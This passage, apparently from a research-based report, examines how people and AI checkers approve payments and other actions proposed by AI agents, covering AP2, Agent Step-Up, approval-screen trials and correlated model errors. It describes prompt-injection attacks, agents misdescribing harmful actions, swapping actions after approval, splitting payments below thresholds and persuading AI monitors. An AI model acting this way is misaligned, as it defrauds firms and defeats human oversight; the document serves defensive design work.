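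The two positions are less opposed than they sound. If five of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous requests and wrongly stops 0.4% of the rest would stop about eight, including four or five dangerous ones. A person who received only those eight, with the reason for each, could spend ten minutes on each and would be in a situation much more like Wauters's game than Anthropic's experiment. The two rates come from different tests of different versions of the classifier, so they only illustrate the idea. Occasionally, a dangerous request would still pass without any human seeing it.

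It is doubtful how far this carries over to payments. The provisional copy that Zhong and colleagues propose works because changes to a file can wait, but a firm can't send €48,200 provisionally. Anthropic tested its classifier on commands, many of which are obviously dangerous, whereas a transfer to the wrong account doesn't look dangerous. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff overlooking the mistakes of an AI that is usually right.

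A better approval prompt might not have prevented one of Amazon's outages. Amazon says an engineer acted on inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A senior reviewer would catch such an error only if she knew the wiki was outdated or checked the advice against a source the agent hadn't read.

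## Proofs and simulations: requests generated from the action instead of by the agent

Under a 2018 EU regulation, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, banks must already link what a payer sees to the payment the bank then makes. Article 5 calls this dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that approves the payment must work only for that amount and payee, so changing either invalidates it. Banks must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

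Feezan Hameed's victims at Lloyds generated codes that released payments they had never seen. Dynamic linking would have shown them an unfamiliar payee and a large amount before they generated the codes. The protection is weaker for batches of payments, because the rule requires the code to match the total amount and the payees, but not the amount each payee receives.

The rule would not have saved the printing firm. The bank would have shown the accounts manager the payee and the amount, €48,200, she would have approved, and the bank would have paid that amount into the thief's account. Dynamic linking ensures that the bank makes the payment shown on the screen, but someone still has to notice if that payment is wrong.

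### What you see is what you sign

Security engineers call the wider goal "what you see is what you sign". Bybit's signers lacked that protection, although their signatures were valid. Schrock (2026), in *Presentation Binding for Human-Authorization Receipts*, gives the example of a screen that shows a $1 invoice while the signature covers an $82,000 transfer.

Schrock's draft, a proposal for an internet standard, would have software build the request's text from the action by fixed rules, so that the same action always produces exactly the same text. An auditor could then regenerate the text from the signed action and compare it with the text that the signing software claims to have shown. This would expose software that drew the screen from the wrong data, but not a hacked phone that reports the correct text while showing its owner something else. Schrock states that this problem remains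 unsolved. Hardware can help, as in Android's Protected Confirmation, which displays the text in an isolated part of the phone and signs exactly that text.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to agents that shop for people. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, according to the alliance's chief technology officer, Kaushik.

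AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. If the user is present, the merchant first signs the contents and price of the cart. The agent then prepares a mandate, which records what the user is authorizing and includes a digest of the signed cart, a short code that changes if the cart data changes. The user reads and approves the mandate on a "trusted surface", which signs it. Before completing the sale, the merchant checks that the digest still matches, so an agent can't alter the cart after the approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model anywhere in the trusted surface.

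However, the agent still supplies both what the user sees and what the user signs. In an example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent's request contains one object with the merchant's name, the amount and the item to show on screen, and a separate object with the mandate to be signed. Unless the trusted surface checks that the two match, a user could read about one purchase and sign for another.

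*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists faithful display among the protocol's security requirements. It concludes that valid signatures don't guarantee that the user wanted the purchase, because an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which covers AP2 and three similar systems, concludes that checking each message by itself is not enough, because the authorization, the payment and the service also have to stay consistent from one party to the next.

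AP2 also has a mode for users who are away. The user first signs limits, such as a maximum price and a list of merchants. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and no human sees the final cart.

### How Agent Step-Up builds a request

AP2 covers purchases. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a design called Agent Step-Up that covers any tool call. They published it in October 2026 and don't claim to have invented its parts. They built it mainly to measure how much each part contributes. For the supplier payment, it would work as follows:

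1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot alter. It can attach an explanation.
2. The gateway turns the call into a standard record that lists the tool, the kind of effect, every value, and every account or recipient. It rejects values it doesn't recognize, and it allows at most one amount.
3. The gateway applies the firm's policy, which allows the action, refuses it or requires approval. If the action needs approval, the agent receives only a reference number.
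4. The gateway builds a card from the record and shows it on the manager's phone.
5. If she approves, her phone signs a message that contains the record's digest.
6. The agent comes back with the reference number, and the gateway carries out the record it stored, once. If the agent now submits different values, nothing runs.

Steps 2 and 4 make this a system-generated request, and steps 5 and 6 provide effect binding.

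The card lists every recipient in its title and makes hidden characters visible. The agent's explanation sits in a closed box with a label warning that it may be false. The gateway also checks whether the user has dealt with each recipient before, so the card could flag account 6614 as new, a fact the agent's summary left out. The manager would still not see the old account number, and the same flag would appear for every honest new supplier.

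*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a card for web browsers that takes the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit. The card also shows whether those values came from the user's instruction or from something the agent read. A similar line on the manager's card could show her that the account number came from an email. In tests with five language models as the browsing agent, between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the card and none succeeded with it. The agents finished 78% of legitimate tasks. The tests covered only 24 scenarios, and a program stood in for the human.

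#### What existing software does

Kodathala and colleagues also audited the approval features of ten software packages that developers use to run agents. They could test effect binding in eight features. Three executed exactly what the approver had approved, one did so only partly, and four let other software change the action after approval. They tested seven features with large numbers of requests, and none limited how many an agent could send during a run. In five packages, a single turn by the agent produced 20 pending approvals.

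They defined twelve classes of attack on approvals, including decoy recipients, padding, label spoofing and threshold splitting. The binding in AP2 and in an approval system from Microsoft resisted every attack they ran on it. Display was weaker than binding. AP2's sample card shows a name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identification number, so two different payees can look the same. In a feature of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect agents to tools, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests.

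### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist within a given model. In their model, the agent could choose every tool call, write any explanation and see everything the gateway sent back. Tamarin proved that an action needing approval runs only if the human approved that same action beforehand, and that each approval works at most once. An outsider needs only the user's public key to verify which action the phone signed.

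The first of these results depends on three assumptions:

- The human decides from the card's own fields and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the phone's owner can register the first key for an account.
- The page that shows the card is honest, so the card matches what the phone signs.

Tamarin finds an attack if any one of them is removed. Without the first, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as sending 5 to Alice. The human believes the description and approves. The signature is valid for the payment of 500, so it serves as evidence that the firm's own manager authorized the theft.

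The assumption that the page shows the request accurately matters because the phone doesn't display the message it signs. Someone who took over the page could show one card and get a signature for another. An agent can't do this by itself unless it can alter the gateway.

Engineers can address the assumptions about keys and pages, but no proof can establish that the human will read carefully, because that is a claim about behavior. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86% of dangerous commands even when shown the true command, so a firm has little reason to assume careful reading.

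### Simulated approvers

No human subjects took part in any of the experiments on Agent Step-Up. Kodathala and colleagues wrote programs to stand in for approvers, and they warn that the results can't show how often people catch attacks. (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* did test approval screens on people.) Three of these programs matter most here:

- The comparing approver checks the whole card against the card that the user's task should have produced.
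- The trusting approver decides from the agent's text whenever the request includes any.
- The glancing approver reads only the prominent fields and misses differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a changed name in an email address.

The main test used AgentDojo, a public collection of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions meant to make an agent do something harmful. The test covered 609 combinations of a task and a planted instruction. In each one, the agent described the harmful action as the one the user had asked for.

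| What the request contains | Harmful actions that passed the comparing approver | Harmful actions that passed the trusting approver |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description only | 54% | 54% |
| The full card, with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| The full card, without the explanation | 3% | 5% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |

The 3% consists entirely of actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as opening a web page. The comparing approver therefore caught every attack that required its approval, as expected of a program that already has the correct card to compare against. The result shows that the card contains enough information to expose these attacks.

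The trusting approver's 54% also follows directly from how it works, because adding a truthful card can't help an approver that ignores it. In the banking tasks, 67% of harmful actions passed this approver with or without the card, and 1% passed when the explanation was removed. Real managers presumably fall somewhere between the two programs, but the simulation doesn't show where.

Binding each approval to a specific action produced the clearest result. In a separate set of scripted attacks, a dishonest agent got approval first, then swapped the action or reused the approval. These attacks always succeeded when the approval did not name the action and never succeeded against Agent Step-Up.

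#### Leaving values off the card

The only details dynamic linking requires are the payee and the amount, and banks have some reason to keep the screen that simple. The trusting approver was safer with a bare screen than with a full card and the agent's explanation, because the bare screen had no text from the agent to believe.

When the agent described its actions honestly, the bare screen did worse than the full card. The glancing approver let through 20% of harmful actions when shown only payee and amount, compared with 6% when shown the full card. An email with an extra recipient or an altered message looks normal on a screen that shows neither. This is less of a problem for payments. In the banking tasks, payee and amount were enough for the comparing approver to stop all but 1% of harmful actions when the descriptions were false.

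#### A second device

In the scripted attacks, approval on a separate phone gave the same result as approval on a trusted card on the agent's own computer in 137 of 140 comparisons, although many people would expect the phone to be safer. In AgentDojo, using the phone made no difference.

The results of the other three comparisons came from an "allow similar" option that only the phone version offered, not from the device itself. This option lets one approval cover later actions of the same kind within limits. It helped the glancing approver but hurt a careless one, who let the attack through 70% of the time instead of 30%, because a single careless click also approved later, similar actions.

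The experiments did not test the main danger a separate phone would guard against, which is an attacker taking over the computer's display. A firm that worries about this still has a good reason to use a phone, and it also gets a signature that an outsider can check.

#### Asking again, and asking too often

An agent can also send many harmful requests and wait for the approver to make a mistake. Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even with these limits, an agent with up to 30 different harmful requests to try got the glancing approver to approve one in 45% to 60% of sessions, compared with every session without the limits.

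The rate with limits is close to the 49% calculated earlier for three attempts against an approver who misses 20% of bad requests. Locking the agent out after one refusal would cut that risk to 20%, but it would also stop work whenever the manager refuses something harmless.

In another test, the agent avoided approval by splitting $500 into ten payments of $50, each below the approval threshold. A limit on the combined amount stopped this completely. The printing firm would need such a limit to stop five payments of €9,640.

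Kodathala and colleagues also simulated approval fatigue, with an approver who becomes more likely to approve with each request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action required approval and in 62% when none did. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't show which is best.

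### Language models as approvers

Some firms already let a language model approve an agent's actions, so this experiment could use real approvers. In each trial, Kodathala and colleagues gave one of 15 models from nine companies the user's original request and an approval request for one action. They tested 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious.

| What the model read | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
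|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The system-generated card | 98% | 16% |

Every model's catch rate rose, from between 13% and 52% on the agent's description to between 90% and 100% on the card. In one case, a user wanted to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, and refused it when they read the card, which listed both recipients.

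The 16% comes mostly from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers put markers such as "<report placeholder>" where a message or file would normally be. The card showed these markers, and many models reasonably objected to sending a placeholder to someone's boss. Models gave this reason in 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards. Without those 88, they would have refused about 2% of harmless actions. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every refusal of a harmful card that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

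If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a model reading the cards would stop nearly all ten. It would also refuse about 158 of the 990 harmless requests at the 16% rate, or about 20 at the 2% rate. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary requests, because the test used harmless actions that looked suspicious.

The agent's explanation did no measurable harm when the models also had the card. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, so these models did not behave like the trusting approver in the simulation. People may respond differently. Models may too if the agent is more persuasive, since the explanations in this test were short. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Za and colleagues in which agents' justifications made AI monitors more likely to approve actions that broke the rules.

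The card's worst results came from plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models caught 88% of these, which was possible because the user's request contained the correct value. An instruction to pay the paper supplier's invoice would not include the correct account number, so a model could refuse the payment because the account is new or approve it because the user asked to pay the supplier.

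### Errors that models share

An AI checker is cheap and doesn't get tired. The 6,120 decisions in that experiment, together with those of a model the researchers excluded, cost $8.48. A firm might therefore hope to reduce the remaining misses by adding models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much extra models contribute when they judge which of two answers is better. In a group of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, the average correlation between the judges' errors was about 0.21. A correlation of 0 would mean that one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 would mean that they always err together. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

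n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which gives about 3.5 for these ten.

More capable models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. On a harder set of questions about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, below the three models' average of 71%.

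Suppose dual control uses two such models, and each misses 8% of harmful requests. If their misses were independent, 0.64% of harmful requests would get past both. At 7.7 times that rate, about 4.9% would, so the second model would catch less than half of what the first one missed.

A strong model and a weak one shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. On these figures, a strong model that misses 8% and a weak one that misses 34% would together miss about 3.6%, which is better than two strong models. The weak model would probably also refuse many good requests, as Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy predicts. Judging answers is a different task from approving payments, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

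*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found almost no difference between judges from the same company and judges from different ones, so buying the checker from a second supplier may help less than a firm expects. Using a different kind of system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models that specialize in making decisions tended to make the same errors.

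These studies compare judges with each other. An AI maker and an AI checker could differ more than those judges do, because they may read different material. If the agent believes the thief's email and the checker never sees it, the email can't mislead both. The card removes that shared cause of error, but it can't remove a blind spot that both models learned in training, such as a tendency to accept a new account number if the name and amount look right.

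### Whether the approver should see the agent's reasoning

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives its customers nearly the opposite advice on explanations. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action "without the reasoning chain, data sources, or potential consequences", because review then becomes a formality. It recommends storing the agent's reasoning and making it available to the reviewer.

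Commands like `python3 setup.py` support AWS's point about bare actions. An explanation could also prevent needless refusals. A few of the 15 models refused harmless requests somewhat more often when the explanation was missing, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence against showing the reasoning is mixed. Anthropic's classifier made better decisions when it didn't see the agent's messages or the results of its tool calls. The card didn't help the trusting approver at all when the explanation stayed on it, but that approver is a program written to believe explanations. The 15 models weren't affected either way. None of these results shows what a human manager should see.

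The three things on AWS's list may need to be treated separately. The agent writes the reasoning chain itself, and a dishonest or deceived agent can put anything in it. Software can often establish the data sources and consequences without the agent, by fetching the original documents, such as Tuesday's email and last month's bank statement, and working out what an action would change. AWS observes this distinction elsewhere in the same guidance, where it advises firms not to let a language model decide how risky a request is if the model has read the same untrusted content. That content could lead the model to call the request low-risk, and it could influence an agent's reasoning in the same way.

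## Trials on people: requests that show more evidence, and rules set in advance

Even when a system-generated card contains every fact an approver needs, only a trial on people can show whether approvers use those facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, describes a trial in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

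### A permitted email that sends forbidden data

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note with a planted instruction and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to email that file to the auditor.

The user lets the agent send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A checker who reads the exact tool call still can't tell that the email breaks the user's instruction, because the problem is the content the agent put into the file several steps earlier.

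The researchers designed a screen for such cases around four principles:

- **Restate the user's instruction.** The screen quotes it word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from software that records what the agent does, and effect binding keeps them from changing after approval.
- **State the combined consequence.** One statement connects the action to the earlier steps that matter. Here it says that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the email would send them to the auditor. It leaves the reviewer to judge whether that breaks the instruction.
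- **Link each claim to evidence.** The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind the statement, and the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

### What each addition achieved

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| With exact values added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
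| With the user's instruction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step, stating the consequence, only rearranged those facts, and its benefit is uncertain. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the stated consequence. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the stated consequence, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

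Stating the consequence did not help when the problem depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

If 10 of 1,000 payment requests were harmful, then at the trial's rates, approvers who saw the fullest screen instead of the short description would stop about three more harmful requests, refuse about 58 more good ones, and spend nearly five more hours reading. That trade-off is worthwhile if each harmful payment is worth €48,200, but not for routine file edits. The estimate of extra refusals is uncertain because it rests on a difference of only seven decisions in the trial.

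Half of the requests in the trial were harmful, which probably kept participants alert. Participants also rated the screens that showed more evidence as much more demanding, so a manager who rarely sees a harmful request may stop reading those screens.

### When the summary is wrong

Every consequence statement in the trial was correct, but in practice software has to work out the consequence, and it will sometimes fail. The researchers tested their software separately on 120 violations. It recognized 107, reported that evidence was missing for six, and missed seven. If reviewers approved all seven missed violations and otherwise did as well as in the trial, about 29% of violations would pass, and the advantage over the log would shrink by roughly half.

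*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a wrong summary. In its first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that browses the web to do tasks and answer questions. One participant, ordering food, believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart held only two. In another task, the agent had to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 results were wrong. In six of those, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

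A second small study compared three ways to summarize a finished task. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combined the agent's log with the checklist, the assumptions and links to the evidence. It put a green check mark beside each requirement recorded as met in the log, even if the log was wrong. Twelve new participants used both this display and the ordinary log.

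| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the study's averages, people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They were slightly more accurate with the new display because they rejected fewer right answers, but it also made them more confident in their mistakes. With only 12 participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence was barely statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence.

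If items get check marks based on the agent's own report, a tidy screen can make the agent's request more convincing without making it more reliable. The printing firm's software should mark the supplier's account as verified only if the software itself has compared the account number with a bank record.

### Rules set in advance

A firm could also try to avoid most approval requests by deciding once, in advance, what the agent may do. Yan compared this with case-by-case approval in August 2026, in a trial with 113 people who did not work in software. Everyone supervised the same 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach), such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

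One group decided on every action as it came up. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. In a third group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user.

The rules made protection worse, as people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules settled nothing in advance. The table shows what happened to the 245 overreach actions this group faced.

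| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

People who set rules in advance approved two-thirds of the prompts they still received, while people who decided case by case approved only 40% of the same seven actions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people who chose "never" saw fewer prompts and were probably the strictest. But that can't explain the result, since 60% of overreaching actions in the rules group went ahead even when those blocked by "never" are included in the total.

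It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. If fatigue were the cause, they should have approved less, because they received about 11 prompts instead of 18. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, much as some of Li and colleagues' participants trusted an agent more because it came with warnings. Before the task, participants had also said which actions the assistant should never take, but when 56 such actions later came up under an "ask" rule, they approved 24 of them.

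Yan added some people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them (a difference of 25.0 points). A bigger limitation is that overreach isn't always harmful. In the rules group, all 31 people who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight did so, and many travelers would welcome that call. The trial therefore shows that "ask" gives weak protection against actions nobody requested, but not how often people would approve a theft.

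"Never" did work, though it also stopped 11 actions that the user's tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked all of the overreach without stopping any required actions, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't know what requests were coming, so it was understandable that they wanted to decide case by case. A firm knows much more about its own payments and can write stricter rules for its staff.

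Software can also enforce a rule without asking anyone. In the separate test of the software behind the consequence screen, two agents carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When the software blocked any action that broke the user's instruction, or that it lacked the evidence to judge, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These results rely on complete records of the agents' actions. With partial records, one agent completed 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 83%.

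*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites supporting evidence from a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

### Delays and retyping

Software can make people pause before they approve, or make them type the detail that matters. The best trials of these ideas are of security warnings, which are like approval requests in that people see many and rarely find a real danger.

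In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked people to review online games. One game's website displayed what looked like a Windows request to install software. The request listed the publisher as Microsoft for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

| Installation request | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% |
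| Highlight moves to the publisher's name, and people must wait five seconds | 31% | 60% |
| People must retype the publisher's name | 32% | 60% |

With the ordinary request, the false name made almost no difference. Both remedies halved the dangerous installations and hardly affected the safe ones.

Even so, nearly a third of those who had to type the false name installed the software. Of these 31 people, 23 could later pick the false name out of a list, so they had read it and gone ahead. In pilot tests, people who went ahead after reading the false name often said that their antivirus software would protect them. Retyping gets people to read a detail, but it doesn't ensure that they recognize that it is wrong or care about it.

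In another experiment, people responded to the same pop-up repeatedly for several minutes. One field held unimportant text until halfway through, when the text changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. Only 14% noticed the instruction the first time it appeared, compared with 59% of those who had the moving highlight and the delay, and 73% of those who had to retype the field. The advantage therefore survived at least a few minutes of heavy repetition. But a thief's account number would be harder to spot than an instruction to press "No", because it looks like any other account number.

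Such obstacles can also discourage people from approving harmless requests. In a smaller experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues used a game that requested extra permissions. Retyping cut approvals of a dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but also cut approvals of a harmless one from 57% to 23%. Doubling the delay to ten seconds didn't help people distinguish the two, since it reduced approvals of both by about the same amount.

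Petelka, Berens and colleagues, in *Restricting the Link*, found something similar with 1,320 people and fake phishing emails. All the warnings they compared showed a suspicious link's true address. Adding a delay of two to five seconds reduced clicks on phishing links from 50.5% to 42.2%, and the length of the delay made no significant difference in the main test. Making people click the true address worked somewhat better, reducing clicks from 49.2% to 38.5%. Both measures also reduced clicks on a harmless link that carried a mistaken warning.

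The warning mattered much more. People clicked on 87.5% of phishing links without one and 43.9% with one, so a firm would do better to start with an accurate notice that an account is new before considering a delay. It may also have to vary the notice. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that people tune out warnings they see repeatedly, and that small changes in appearance led them to heed warnings 20% more often.

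A delay before the manager can approve could also give them time to think through the request. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites research in which people had to reason about a problem before seeing an AI's recommendation. This can make them less likely to follow bad advice, though they often find such systems harder to use. The research gives some support for showing the manager the agent's explanation last.

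### Planted requests and an opposing AI

A firm can test whether these measures work on its own staff by planting harmful requests that software will never carry out, even if approved, and counting how many the approvers refuse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such tests for AI companies, where AI monitors do most of the reviewing and less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer. It reports that nobody has run or published a comparable test of those reviewers.

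The best evidence so far that testing improves checking comes from Cymek's simulated chemical plant, where people working in pairs kept up their effort if they expected to hear their individual results. It is still unclear whether the same would happen in a payments office.

A firm would need to plant a fair number of harmful requests to measure how often the accounts manager catches them. If she refuses six out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If she refuses 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planting so many also makes harmful requests more common, which may keep her alert, so the measured rate may hold only while the firm keeps planting them.

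Asking an approver how carefully she checks is no substitute for testing what she catches. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which planted defects in an agent's programming work, distinguishes how thorough people thought they were from what they did to check and whether they fixed the defect. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least.

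The evidence for a second AI that argues against approval comes from groups predicting risk, rather than from a manager approving payments alone. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate for such groups. It led them to examine the information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions. A second AI that had read only the agent's summary also could not do much to challenge the old account number, and if it objected to every payment, the manager would soon ignore it.

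### The supplier payment on a better screen

The best-supported design for the printing firm would be a screen like this one, built from the tool call, the bank's records and the original documents.

| Part of the screen | What the accounts manager reads | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay €48,200 today to the account ending in 6614 | Exact values accompanied a fall in harmful approvals from 55.0% to 43.3% |
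| Her instruction and the history | "Pay the paper supplier once the invoice matches the order and the delivery." Last month's payment went to the account ending in 2087. The new number came from an email on Tuesday | The instruction and log accompanied a further fall to 32.5% |
| Combined consequence | This would be the firm's first payment to this account, and Tuesday's email is the only source for the number | A further fall to 24.2%, which may be chance |
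| Missing evidence | No record of a call to the supplier | No separate test |
| Agent's explanation | Closed until she has recorded her own view | Thinking first reduced reliance on bad AI advice in other tasks |

Each statement would link to the email or bank record behind it. The manager could see in a few seconds what the agent's cheerful summary left out, even if she suspected nothing.

Making her retype the account number would add little here, because the software can already compare the old number with the new one.

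Since the software can detect a changed account number, the firm could have it hold every payment to a changed account until someone calls the supplier on a phone number from before the change and records the result. Unlike "ask me about new accounts", this rule doesn't depend on her mood. If ten payments in 1,000 involve a changed account and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take less than two hours in total. Her judgment would then matter most for dangers that no rule covers, such as an invoice for paper that nobody needed.

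Nobody has tested this combination on people who approve real payments. The percentages come from trials in which volunteers judged emails, shared documents and purchases, with nothing of their own at stake.

A patient attacker could still get around the hold if the software checks payments against a record the agent can edit. Suppose the thief's email leads the agent to change the account number in the firm's supplier list a week before it prepares the payment. If the software compares the payment with that list, the hold never applies, and the screen shows that the account matches the firm's records. The manager would have to trace the number back through the list to the email, and on multi-step problems like this, reviewers did no better with the stated consequence than with the log. The software should therefore compare the account with the one the bank last paid, because the agent can't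 edit that record.
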